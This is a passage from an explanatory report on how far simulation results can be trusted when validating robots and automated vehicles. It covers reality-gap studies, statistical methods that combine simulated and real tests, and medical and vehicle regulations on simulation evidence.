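Both rates are uncertain. Even if the 15 runs were independent, one unsafe run would be compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 32%. The share of missed failures also depends on which cases the researchers tested. Cases that failed in simulation were far more common in their tests than in the simulation, so the simulator appears to miss a smaller share of real failures than it would in a random sample of cases.

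The dummy's timing on the track also did not exactly match the simulation, because an operator started it by hand after a countdown. To allow for this, Fremont and colleagues simulated four of the track runs five more times each, using the actual timings. On a measure that averages differences in position and timing along the car's path, the track runs differed from their simulations by 0.90 to 1.39, while repeated simulations differed from each other by only 0.17 to 0.37. Chance variation within the simulator was therefore too small to explain the difference. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not accurately model a slight uphill slope.

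A simulated run and a track run can receive the same verdict for different reasons. In the collision on the track, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In four of the other five unsafe track runs, it kept switching between giving way and going first. The researchers diagnosed only the track runs, so their results do not show whether the simulated car failed for the same reasons.

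### Sensors, motion, behaviour and verdicts

A developer can compare simulation and reality at four levels: what the sensors detect, how the machine moves in response to a command, what the whole system does, and whether it passes the test. Agreement at one level doesn't guarantee agreement at the next.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested this with a small car that followed a marked track and avoided obstacles. They used two driving programs. One was a neural network that steered from camera images, trained on real driving. The other used a depth sensor to locate obstacles and then planned a path around them. The researchers ran both in four ways:

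- Simulation only.
- Vehicle-in-the-loop, in which the real car moved but the program received simulated sensor data.
- Mixed reality, in which the real car moved and the program received real sensor data with virtual objects added.
- Fully real tests.

Both programs passed every run on an easy course. On a harder course and in an unfamiliar room, the number of failed runs depended on the method:

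| Program and course | Real | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 |

The simulator predicted failures that did not occur in real runs and did not predict some that did. The camera program left the track in every simulated run of the hard course but in none of the real ones. In the unfamiliar room, it left the track in every real run but in none of the simulated ones. The simulator also predicted none of the depth-sensor program's four real failures, which were two collisions and two departures from the track.

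The vehicle-in-the-loop results show that accurate motion alone is not enough to predict real behaviour. This method uses the real car, so it moved almost as it did in the real tests. Over three seconds of straight driving, the distance differed by about 1 cm on average, compared with 87 cm in simulation. Yet the camera program failed all five runs on the hard course because it was steering from simulated images. On an image similarity scale where 1 means identical, the simulated images of obstacles scored 0.21 against real ones, while the mixed-reality images scored 0.93.

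Differences in motion between the simulated and real cars did not always change the outcome. The simulated car's left turns had a radius of 0.98 m, compared with 1.79 m in reality. But when Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the depth-sensor program the exact positions of the obstacles, it passed all eight runs of the hard course both in simulation and in reality, and the distance between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 m to 0.25 m. The program probably corrected most of the steering error as it drove. The improvement with exact positions is also the best evidence that the missed failures came from perception.

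Failure counts can be similar even when the behaviour differs. The vehicle-in-the-loop tests reproduced two failures of the depth-sensor program, but the car hit a different obstacle and left the track in a different place.

Some of these differences could be due to chance. If the failure rate were the same in simulation and reality, all four failures in 16 runs would occur in the eight real runs about 4% of the time. For the camera program on the hard course, the same calculation gives 0.4%. The researchers also warn that the differences may be larger because the car was small and the simulator's images were not fully realistic. Mixed reality agreed best with the real tests, but it needs a real car and a real track, so it loses much of simulation's advantage in speed and cost.

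A small difference in behaviour can also reverse a verdict if the system is close to the limit, as the delivery robot is at 4.1 m/s but not at 2.8 m/s.

Few researchers use several kinds of measure to compare simulation with reality. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the reality gap in automated driving. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or perception, 96 compared driving behaviour, 37 compared vehicle dynamics, and 34 reported safety outcomes, such as collisions. Sixty-one studies used at least two of these four kinds of measure, 9 used at least three, and 3 used all four. Only 8 of the 235 studies reported a rate of passes, failures or human takeovers.

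Even those 61 studies may not have tested whether a difference in sensor data changed the driving, or whether the change in driving altered the verdict, and the mapping does not establish how many did. It covers only peer-reviewed papers from 2018 onwards, so it leaves out companies' unpublished comparisons. The researchers call for new collections of paired tests that report the full two-by-two table and separate routine cases from those close to the pass mark.

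### Correlation and rank agreement

Robotics researchers often summarise a comparison with a correlation. If setting *i* has a predicted success rate *pᵢ* and an observed rate *oᵢ*, with averages *p̄* and *ō*, the correlation is

*r* = Σ(*pᵢ* − *p̄*)(*oᵢ* − *ō*) / √[Σ(*pᵢ* − *p̄*)² Σ(*oᵢ* − *ō*)²].

It measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and it ignores how far the predictions are from the truth. Suppose five settings have these success rates:

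| Setting | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 90% | 92% | 94% | 96% | 98% |
| Real | 50% | 52% | 54% | 56% | 58% |

The values in each row differ from that row's average by −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 points. The numerator of the correlation formula is 16 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 16 = 40 and the denominator is √(40 × 40) = 40, so the correlation is 1. The average error, Σ(*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)/*n*, is 40 percentage points.

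A developer who only wants the best of the five settings will correctly choose E from the simulation results. But if the robot must have at least 85% success to be released, the developer will accept all five settings in simulation, although none of them comes close to 85% in reality.

Correlation also depends on how much the settings' real success rates differ. Suppose the simulator's errors for five settings are +4, −4, 0, +4 and −4 points. If the real success rates are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%, the correlation is 0.99. If they are 50, 52, 54, 56 and 58%, the same errors give a correlation of 0.45, and a developer who picks the setting with the highest simulated success rate gets the second-best one. A high correlation across very different policies is therefore weak evidence that a simulator is accurate enough for tuning one of them, because tuning usually means choosing between similar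 candidates.

Rank agreement measures only whether simulation puts the settings in the right order. *Kendall's tau* compares every pair. If simulation and reality agree on the order of *C* pairs and disagree on *D*, with no ties, then

*τ* = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*).

A tau of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse order. In the Habitat navigation study, turning off wall sliding reduced the number of wrongly ordered pairs from nine to five out of 36, which raises tau from 0.50 to 0.72 if there were no ties. *Spearman's rank correlation*, a similar measure, applies the correlation formula to the ranks.

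Both measures give an error at the top of the list the same weight as one anywhere else. If a simulator ranks five settings correctly except that it swaps the best two, one of the 10 pairs is wrong and tau is 0.8. A developer who chooses the top-ranked setting loses only the difference between the best and the second best. If a simulator ranks 20 settings correctly except that it puts the worst one first, 19 of the 190 pairs are wrong and tau is again 0.8, but the developer chooses the worst setting.

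Developers should expect that second pattern when a search exploits an omission in the simulation, so they should also compare the chosen setting's real performance with that of a few others that scored slightly lower in simulation.

### Correlations for robot arms

Recent papers on robot simulators report high correlations with real-world results. For *MolmoSpaces*, Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) built more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes and tested general-purpose robot policies in them without further training. For picking up objects, the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.96, and the Spearman rank correlation was 0.98. The real results came from 752 pick-up tasks in RoboArena, a project in which many groups test policies on their own robots.

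This is good evidence that the simulator can rank these policies on picking up objects. It is weaker evidence about their success rates, because the tests were not paired. The real robots worked in different places with different objects, and the RoboArena scores gave partial credit for unfinished tasks. There were fewer real trials of opening and closing things such as drawers and cabinets. The correlations for those tasks were still positive but more uncertain, so the figure of 0.96 should not be applied to them.

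The simulated scores also depended on details that a paired test would have to match. An older policy, π₀, came within 1 percentage point of the newer π₀.₅ when instructions were worded like those common in the policies' training data, but was 14 points behind with other wording. Kim and colleagues found that a robot sometimes completed a task and then undid it before time ran out. A simulator that stops at the first success would give such a robot a higher score than a real test that checks only at the end.

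In *WorldComposer*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026) built simulated copies of particular rooms from panoramic photographs. They tested four policies on a two-armed robot, with tasks that included handling liquids and soft objects, and reported a strong correlation between simulated and real results. Each configuration had 100 simulated trials but only 20 real ones. Ten successes in 20 trials would be compatible with a true success rate from about 27% to 73%, so the real trials can distinguish a good policy from a bad one but not two similar settings.

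Lu and colleagues also trained policies on 50 simulated demonstrations. These policies succeeded 33% of the time in unfamiliar real scenes, the same rate as policies trained on 50 real demonstrations. This is evidence that the simulator produces useful training data, but it doesn't show that the simulator can predict a policy's real success rate.

### The area between two distributions

Success rates discard information about how narrowly each run passed or failed. For a quantity such as stopping distance, a developer can compare all the results at once. Let *P*(*x*) be the share of simulated runs with a result of *x* or less, and *O*(*x*) the same share for real runs. The area between the two curves is

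*A* = ∫ |*P*(*x*) − *O*(*x*)| d*x*.

The area between the simulated and observed cumulative distribution curves has the same units as the measurement, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Suppose a simulated robot always stops in 2.5 m, while the real one stops in 1.9 m half the time and 3.1 m the other half. The averages are the same, but the curves differ by 0.5 all the way from 1.9 m to 3.1 m, so the area is 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 m. If the stopping limit is 3 m, a developer who compared only the averages would not notice that half the real stops exceed it.

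The area does not show whether an error is harmless or dangerous. In the track tests, it is 3.5 m for Marginal 1, where the real car stayed further from the pedestrian than predicted and both runs were safe. It is only 1.5 m for Marginal 3, which had the near miss.

The area between the predicted and observed cumulative distributions is also insensitive to rare failures. The delivery robot's camera dropout lengthens one stop in 1,000 by 2.05 m, which gives an area of 0.001 × 2.05 m, or about 2 mm. A robot that never hit anything but always stopped in 2.95 m instead of the predicted 2.92 m would have an area of 3 cm, about 15 times as large.

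## Estimating the real failure rate from many simulated and few real tests

A developer with thousands of simulated runs and a few dozen real ones would like to use both to estimate how often the system will fail. How much the simulated runs can improve that estimate depends on what the developer can learn from the real tests alone.

### Real tests alone

Suppose a robot fails in a share *p* of real encounters, independently each time. The chance that it gets through *n* tests without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that would still give a clean record 5% of the time, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

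*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This 95% upper bound, often called the rule of three, is the one used earlier for the million simulated runs. One failure among the *n* tests raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

With a speed limit of 4.1 m/s, the delivery robot hits an obstacle in 1 of every 1,000 encounters. These collisions happen when its camera drops out, and its developer would probably not discover them in a few hundred tests.

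| Real tests | Chance of seeing no failure | Upper bound if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 3% |
| 300 | 74% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 5% | 0.1% |

If a robot collides with something in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, it takes 2,995 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision. After 300 tests without a collision, the developer can claim with 95% confidence only that the robot fails in fewer than 1 encounter in 100. At 100 encounters a day, that could still mean about one collision a day. The developer would need about 110,000 tests without a collision to show that the robot will hit something less than once a year.

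The bound, like the best score in a simulated search, is too optimistic if it comes from the same tests that the developer used to choose the setting. Suppose ten speed limits all have a true failure rate of 1%, and each gets 300 tests. Each has a 5% chance of passing every test, so the chance that at least one of them does is about 40%. The developer can avoid this problem by running new tests on the chosen setting, or by using a bound that holds for all ten settings at once, which is about 5.3/*n*.

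### Correcting the simulated average

*Prediction-powered inference* is used to improve estimates based on a small number of real measurements by combining them with many predictions. Statisticians have used it for tasks such as classifying galaxies, where people label a few images and a computer labels the rest. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies it to robots, with simulated runs in place of the computer's labels.

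The developer draws test cases at random from the conditions the robot will meet, simulates all of them, and repeats a random few in reality. The estimate is the average simulated result plus a correction, which is the average difference between reality and simulation in the paired tests:

estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *fⱼ* + (1/*n*) Σ (*yᵢ* − *fᵢ*).

Here *f* is a simulated result and *y* a real one, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The first sum covers the *N* cases that were only simulated, and the second covers the *n* pairs. The simulator's errors in the two sums cancel out on average, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the simulator is.

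Suppose 95% of 10,000 simulated runs succeed. In 100 paired tests, 95 succeed in simulation and 88 succeed in reality. Eight of the simulated successes fail in reality, and one simulated failure succeeds. The correction is (1 − 8)/100 = −7 percentage points, so the estimated real success rate is 95% − 7% = 88%.

The real tests alone also give 88%, because the pass rate in simulation was the same on the paired cases as on the others. If only 92 of the 100 paired cases had passed in simulation, those cases would have looked harder than usual, and the estimate would have been 95% + (88% − 92%) = 91%. The simulated runs therefore help by showing whether the cases used in the real tests happened to be easy or hard.

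This makes the estimate a little more precise. The differences *yᵢ* − *fᵢ* have a variance of 0.09 − 0.07² = 0.0851, and the simulated results have a variance of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The standard error is

√(0.0851/100 + 0.0475/10,000) ≈ 0.029,

or 2.9 percentage points. For the real tests alone it is √(0.88 × 0.12/100) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 points. Getting from 3.2 to 2.9 with real tests alone would take about 23 more of them, so 10,000 simulated runs have done the work of 23 real ones. A million simulated runs would do hardly any better, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 pairs.

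### Why disagreement reduces the gain

The gain depends on how often simulation and reality give the same result on individual tests. In every row of the following table, the system passes 95 of the 100 paired tests in simulation and 88 in reality, so the estimate is 88%.

| Simulated passes that fail | Simulated failures that pass | Standard error | Real tests that would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
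| 7 | 0 | 2.6 points | 161 |
| 8 | 1 | 2.9 points | 123 |
| 9 | 2 | 3.2 points | 100 |
| 10 | 3 | 3.5 points | 84 |

In the third row, the simulated runs do not improve the estimate, and in the fourth they make it worse than an estimate from the real tests alone. In general, simulation helps only if the differences between paired simulated and real results vary less than the real results do.

This condition simplifies when failures are rare. The variance of the real results is roughly the share of cases that fail in reality, and the variance of the differences is roughly the share in which simulation and reality disagree. Both shares include the failures that the simulator misses. Subtracting them leaves the correctly predicted failures in the first share and the false alarms in the second, so simulation helps only if its correct failure predictions outnumber its false alarms.

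A developer can limit the damage from a poor simulator by giving it less weight. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, multiply the simulated results by a number chosen to make the variance as small as possible. With *n* pairs, *k* extra simulated runs and a correlation *ρ* between paired results, the variance of the estimate is

(*σ*²/*n*) × (1 − *ρ*² *k*/(*k* + *n*)),

where *σ*² is the variance of the real results. With the best weight, this is never larger than the variance from real tests alone. When simulated runs are plentiful, the share of real tests saved is about *ρ*². A correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of them, and it takes a correlation of about 0.71 to save half.

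In practice, the developer has to estimate both the weight and the variance from the same few pairs. Badithela and colleagues warn that this can make the margin of error too small, and in their tests the problem got worse as they added simulated runs. Luo and colleagues note that full validation also has to measure rare extremes and target known failure modes, which their method does not try to do.

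### What the robot-arm tests saved

Badithela and colleagues tested their method on a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They scored each attempt from 0 for no grasp to 1 for full success, used 60 paired tests at a time, and chose intervals that hold for small samples.

The first policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate. Its simulated and real scores had a correlation of about 0.7, and the method needed over 25% fewer real tests to produce an equally narrow interval. The second was the general-purpose policy π₀, which the researchers had trained further on seven objects. Its correlation was 0.59, and the method needed over 20% fewer real tests.

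The researchers then left out the hardest of π₀'s four starting positions. The average real score rose to 0.98, the correlation fell to −0.05, and the simulated runs no longer helped. The paired differences had a variance of 0.029, about twice the real scores' variance of 0.014. This result matters most for safety because a developer about to release a robot usually has one that nearly always succeeds.

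The savings also depend on the paired and simulated-only cases coming from the same population. The researchers had no large collection of objects with matching 3D models, so most of the simulated-only objects came from a public library. With all four starting positions, π₀'s average simulated score was 0.820 on the real objects' models and 0.772 on the library's. Its average real score was 0.825, but the corrected estimate was about 0.78. The correction improves the estimate if the 120 real objects happened to be easy examples of what the robot will meet, but introduces an error if the library's objects are harder than those the robot will meet.

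*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) has since applied the same estimator to finer measures of how well a robot handles objects. It builds the simulated copy of each real scene with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged blobs. Closer copies could raise the correlation between simulated and real results and so reduce the number of real tests needed, but the test cases still have to be a random sample of the robot's later work.

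### Combining measurements of separate parts

Sometimes nobody can test the complete system, for example because its parts come from different suppliers and no one has assembled them yet. Reeb, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation*, developed a method at Bosch for this situation. It turns bench measurements of each part into an upper limit on the whole system's failure rate:

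1. Simulate the complete system many times and record every signal that passes between its parts.
2. Measure how far the simulated inputs may be from the inputs the system will receive in use.
3. Take the first part's bench measurements, and find the mixture of them that would put its real output furthest from the simulated output. The mixture must respect the limit from step 2.
4. Use the result as the limit on the next part's input, and repeat until the last part.
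5. Find the highest failure rate that is consistent with the final limit.

Step 3 is an optimisation problem. If *q* is the simulated distribution of a signal, *p* the unknown real one, and *D* a measure of the distance between two distributions, the limit on a part's output is

*B*(out) = the largest *D*(*p*, *q*) at the output for which *D*(*p*, *q*) at the input is at most *B*(in).

If a brake stops more slowly when it is hot, for instance, the method assumes as many hot stops as the input limit allows.

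The researchers tried this on eight mathematical test problems, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and compared it with two simpler methods. One calculated a 95% bound from the simulated failures alone. The other built a second model from the bench data and used the difference between the two models as a safety margin. The table gives the share of 40 trials in which each method's upper bound was below the true rate.

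| Simulation | Discrepancy propagation | Simulated failures alone | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5% | 0% | 17.5% |
| Wrong model | 0% | 22.5% | 27.5% |
| Wrong inputs | 0% | 67.5% | 70% |
| Both wrong | 0% | 67.5% | 75% |

Discrepancy propagation was far more reliable, but its bounds were very loose. When both the model and the inputs were wrong, the average bounds for the eight problems ranged from 13.5% to 93%, and an upper bound of 93% on the failure rate is almost useless to a developer. Reeb and colleagues accept that the bounds are too high for most safety decisions and suggest using them as a check before expensive real-world tests.

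The guarantee also holds only if the bench measurements cover every input that each part will receive. For a part that behaves randomly, the developer must know the whole range of its responses to each input. The simulator must also connect the parts as the real system does. If it has no link between a motor and the camera next to it, the method would miss the motor overheating the camera. The method does not yet handle feedback loops, which rules out most robots, because a robot's movements change what its sensors detect.

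This method has an advantage in finding omissions because parts are often much cheaper to test than whole systems. A supplier could run the delivery robot's camera on a bench for days and record many dropouts. The method would then include those dropouts in its estimate of the failure rate, even if the simulator's camera model never drops out.

### Measuring the largest gap

A different approach is to find out how much worse reality can be than simulation, and then subtract that from the simulated result. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, give each run a margin, which is positive if the robot meets its requirements. Let *S*(*d*) and *R*(*d*) be the average simulated and real margins under test condition *d*. For every condition,

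*R*(*d*) ≥ *S*(*d*) − |*R*(*d*) − *S*(*d*)| ≥ (lowest *S*) − (largest gap).

The researchers used Bayesian optimisation to search for the lowest simulated margin and the largest gap. Searching for the largest gap requires real runs, but only in the conditions that the search program picks.

The researchers tried this method on a four-legged robot that had to reach a commanded walking speed and hold it. The lowest simulated margin was 0.014, a narrow pass. The largest gap between simulation and the real robot in the laboratory was 0.105, so the real margin could be as low as −0.091. The real robot did fail, with a margin of −0.045 in its worst test. The researchers think the battery was losing charge, an effect that robot simulators usually leave out, but they did not need to know the cause for the method to warn correctly of a possible failure.

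The largest gap on a ramp outside the building was 0.127, so the laboratory figure would have been too small there. The method also assumes that the gap changes smoothly between conditions, and the developer has to supply a limit on how sharply it can change. Because the method uses average margins, it is a poor guide to rare failures. For example, the delivery robot's dropouts lengthen its average stopping distance by only 2 mm.

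Later that year, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, sampled the gap at random instead. They put a robot in a random position, gave it a random command, and measured how far its next movement differed from the simulator's prediction. After *N* such samples, they took the largest gap so far as the bound. The confidence that a new gap will exceed it with a probability of at most *ε* is

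1 − (1 − *ε*)ᴺ.

This is the rule-of-three calculation, with a gap larger than any seen so far counted as a failure. With 95% confidence, the bound covers at least 99.5% of new gaps given 600 samples from a small wheeled robot, and at least 97% given 100 samples from a four-legged robot.

The researchers then added random disturbances of up to this size to the simulator and looked for controllers that still avoided obstacles. The chosen controllers succeeded in all 40 runs on the wheeled robots and all 10 on the four-legged one. However, 10 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, by the exact version of the rule of three.

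The 99.5% applies to a single step, and a run could last 200 steps. If the steps were independent, the chance that every gap in a run stayed within the bound would be 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. A gap above the bound would not necessarily cause a crash, but 99.5% is still not the success rate of a whole run.

A single figure for the gap also has to be large enough for the worst conditions, which can make the robot needlessly cautious in other conditions. More recent methods let the gap vary with the robot's state and the command it receives. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, found that one earlier such method did not account for random variation. When they ran its controller 1,000 times from the same starting point in a simulator with random variation, the robot hit an obstacle 44 times. Their method averages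 repeated runs at many points and adds allowances for chance and for the space between the points. However, it measures the gap between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator, which they assume is close to reality, so the gap would not include an effect missing from both.

### Testing a new policy on the old one's records

If a safe system is already in use, its records contain real effects that no one has modelled. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) uses these records to test a new policy before it controls the real system. The policy already in use must act partly at random. Each recorded event is then weighted by how much more or less likely the new policy would have been to take the actions that led to it.

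Suppose a warehouse robot's old policy takes corners fast 20% of the time, and the new one would do so 60% of the time. In the records, the robot skids on 5% of fast corners and 1% of slow ones. Each fast corner counts 0.6/0.2 = 3 times, and each slow one 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 times. The new policy's predicted skid rate is

0.2 × 3 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.5 × 1% = 3.4%,

compared with 1.8% for the old one. The skids may come from dust that the simulator lacks, but the prediction includes them because every number comes from real corners.

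The developer releases the new policy only if an upper bound on its average cost, such as its skid rate, is below a fixed limit with at least 95% confidence. The simulator's quality affects only how much real data is needed to show this. Tangri and Calliess also set a total for the chance of ever releasing an unsafe policy and divide it among all future tests. In the simplest version, the first test gets half of that total, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and so on.

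The main assumption is that the new policy never does anything much more often than the old policy did. This excludes many of the changes a developer would most like to test. If the delivery robot has never driven faster than 2.8 m/s, its records contain no encounters at 4.1 m/s to reweight. The old policy must also be safe, and the developer must not use the test records to train or choose the new policy.

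### A failure that is in neither sample

None of these methods can correct for a failure mechanism that is missing from the simulator and did not occur in the real tests. Suppose the delivery robot's developer runs 100 paired tests at 4.1 m/s. There is a 90% chance that the camera works in all of them. If so, the robot succeeds in all 100 tests both in simulation and in reality, the correction is zero, and the estimated success rate is 100% with a standard error of zero.

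More simulated runs cannot help estimate the rate of failures caused by camera dropouts, because the simulated camera never drops out. The other methods are also limited by what their data contains. A bench test without a dropout passes none on to the next part, the largest gap in a sample may be smaller than gaps outside it, and the old policy's records contain only past failures. Even the Good–Turing estimate of how often new types of anomaly will appear is calculated from recorded anomalies.

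Real tests are still useful against unknown mechanisms, because the rule of three puts an upper limit on the total failure rate from all causes, including those nobody has thought of. After 300 tests without a failure, the developer still can't tell whether the camera can drop out, but knows that dropouts and all other causes together are unlikely to make the robot fail in more than 1% of encounters. If the true failure rate were 5%, the chance of 300 tests without a failure would be about 1 in 5 million. For a robot that can only bump gently into things, a limit of 1% may be enough.

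The limit holds only if the real tests are representative of later use. Suppose the camera drops out in 10% of encounters on very hot days and never otherwise, and 10% of the robot's encounters will happen on such days. The overall failure rate would be 1%, but tests run in winter would show no failures, however many there were.

A developer who knows which conditions are missing from the tests can allow for the worst. If a share *h* of later encounters will take place in untested conditions, the total failure rate is at most

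(1 − *h*) × 3/*n* + *h*,

since the robot might fail every time in those conditions. With 300 clean tests and *h* = 10%, the limit rises from 1% to 10.9%. More tests in winter could never bring it below 10%, whereas tests on hot days would reduce *h* itself.

Representative tests also differ from the tests that are best at finding omissions in the simulation. Physical runs chosen for their sharp turns, like those of Parashar and colleagues, give little information about the failure rate in ordinary use, while a random sample of ordinary use may contain no sharp turns. A developer who wants both to find missing mechanisms and to estimate the failure rate should therefore set aside some real tests for each purpose and calculate the rate only from the random ones.

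## Rules for accepting simulation evidence and monitoring after release

A regulator or the developer's own safety team must decide whether the simulated results, real tests and estimated failure rate justify releasing the system. Medical regulators have the most general rules for judging a simulation, and vehicle regulators have since written similar ones.

### How much evidence a decision needs

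In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for judging simulations of medical devices. The name stands for verification and validation. The FDA recommends the standard in its own guidance, which it issued in November 2023. Under V&V 40, a developer takes five steps:

1. State the question, such as whether a delivery robot can travel at 4.1 m/s on dry, level pavement and still stop within 3 m.
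2. Define the simulation's context of use, including any other evidence that will help answer the question.
3. Assess the "model risk". This depends on the simulation's influence on the decision and on the harm that a wrong decision could cause.
4. Set a goal for each of 13 "credibility factors", such as the quality of the code, the equations and assumptions, the match between simulated and physical tests, and the relevance of those tests to the context of use. Higher model risk calls for stricter goals.
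5. Gather the evidence and compare it with the goals.

If the evidence is insufficient, the developer can improve the simulator, collect more data, narrow the context of use, or add physical tests to rely less on the simulation.

The same simulator can therefore be good enough for one decision but not for another. Under the standard, the developer and the reviewer decide how much evidence is needed, so the amounts in this table are only examples for the robot's speed limit.

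| Use of the simulation | Influence | Possible harm | Reasonable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose which speeds to try on an empty track | Low, because the track tests decide | A damaged robot | Code checks and a few braking tests |
| Set the limit for a warehouse with trained staff, alongside 300 real encounters | Medium | A bruised worker | Paired tests at several speeds and loads |
| Set the limit for public pavements with no further tests | High | An injured child | Paired tests up to the proposed limit, fault injection, and bench tests of every sensor |

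The framework requires a developer to justify using the simulator for a particular decision, but it doesn't identify what the simulator lacks. When assessing the factor for equations and assumptions, a reviewer might notice that the delivery robot's simulator omits camera dropout, but only if they think to ask why the simulated camera never fails.

The FDA's guidance covers simulations based on physics or biological mechanisms. It does not apply to standalone machine-learning models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. A developer who tests a sales agent on customers played by a language model can apply the same reasoning but has no equivalent official guidance from the FDA.

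### A diabetes simulator that replaced animal trials

The best-known simulator accepted by a regulator represents people with type 1 diabetes, who make little or no insulin. Insulin lowers blood sugar, and too much can cause seizures or unconsciousness. An automatic insulin controller reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and sets the dose that a pump delivers. Developers must choose how strongly the controller reacts to high or falling blood sugar, and they used to test those settings on animals before trying them on people.

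Researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of Padova built a simulator to replace animal trials of insulin controllers. They based its model of digestion, glucose and insulin on detailed measurements taken after a meal in 204 people without diabetes, then adapted it to type 1 diabetes. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes 300 virtual patients, split equally among adults, adolescents and children. In January 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials.

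The first human study followed quickly. *Multinational Study of Subcutaneous Model-Predictive Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes Mellitus* (Kovatchev et al., 2010) reports that designing the controller entirely in simulation took less than six months, compared with years for animal trials. Twenty adults then spent two 22-hour sessions in hospital, one with their usual dosing and one with the controller. With the controller, overnight episodes of low blood sugar fell from 23 to 5, and the share of the night within the target range rose from 64% to 78%.

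The FDA had accepted that a good result in the simulator could justify a supervised trial, in which doctors could treat low blood sugar at once, but not selling the controller. In V&V 40's terms, the simulation had a great deal of influence, but supervision limited the harm from a wrong decision.

That precaution mattered because the first version described low blood sugar poorly. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014), in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator: New Features*, added two mechanisms:

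- When blood sugar falls below a threshold, the body's insulin-driven use of glucose rises more steeply than the old equations allowed.
- The hormone glucagon makes the liver release glucose. In the new version, its secretion depends on insulin, on how low blood sugar is, and on how fast it is changing.

Omitting the first mechanism makes simulated blood sugar fall too little, so a controller that gives too much insulin can look safe. Omitting the second can make it fall too far, which produces false alarms. The two errors could partly cancel out in an average but remain large for individual patients. Whatever parameter values a developer chose, the old version also could not have been used to test a pump that delivers glucagon as well as insulin.

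The FDA accepted the extended simulator in 2013. Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014) then compared it with clinical data in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces of a Clinical Trial*. Twenty-four patients each ate dinner and breakfast on two occasions, once with their usual dosing and once with a controller, which gave 96 records of blood sugar after a meal. The researchers found good agreement between the simulator and these records.

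That validation covered single meals. In 2018 Visentin and colleagues published another version of the simulator that covered whole days. It added changes in a patient's response to insulin over the day and the rise in blood sugar that many patients have around dawn. The researchers were still adding mechanisms that affect the choice of dose ten years after the first approval.

### What driving rules require of virtual tests

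The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum that writes international vehicle rules, whose members include the United States, China and Japan. The forum's method for assessing automated driving combines virtual tests, track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer, and monitoring after release, so that each covers some of the others' gaps.

UN Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. A manufacturer may use simulation for situations that are hard to create on a track or road, but must show that the simulator is valid for those situations and compare its results with physical tests. Simulation cannot replace the physical tests the regulation requires.

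EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles and is more detailed. Its preamble explains that authorities need criteria for judging manufacturers' validation results, in particular those from virtual tools (EUR-Lex). The manufacturer must document:

- What the simulator is for, along with its assumptions, limits and sources of uncertainty.
- The data behind it, and how engineers calibrated its parameters.
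- Checks of the code, and tests of how sensitive the results are to each input.
- The physical tests used for comparison, the measures of agreement, and why the remaining differences are acceptable.
- The experience of the people who ran it, and the version that produced each result submitted for approval.

The new UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems extends this approach to many kinds of vehicle. In July 2024 a UNECE drafting group received a proposal, listed as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2024), to make the forum's guidelines on the credibility of virtual tests binding. The forum approved the regulation in June 2026, together with a matching global technical regulation for countries that use a different legal system, such as the United States.

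Regulation 185 will become binding in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of member countries object. The United Nations (2026) gave them six months to do so in a notice dated 30 July 2026, whereas UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. The regulation's text is in document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/137. A guide to interpreting it will come later and may be put to a vote in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

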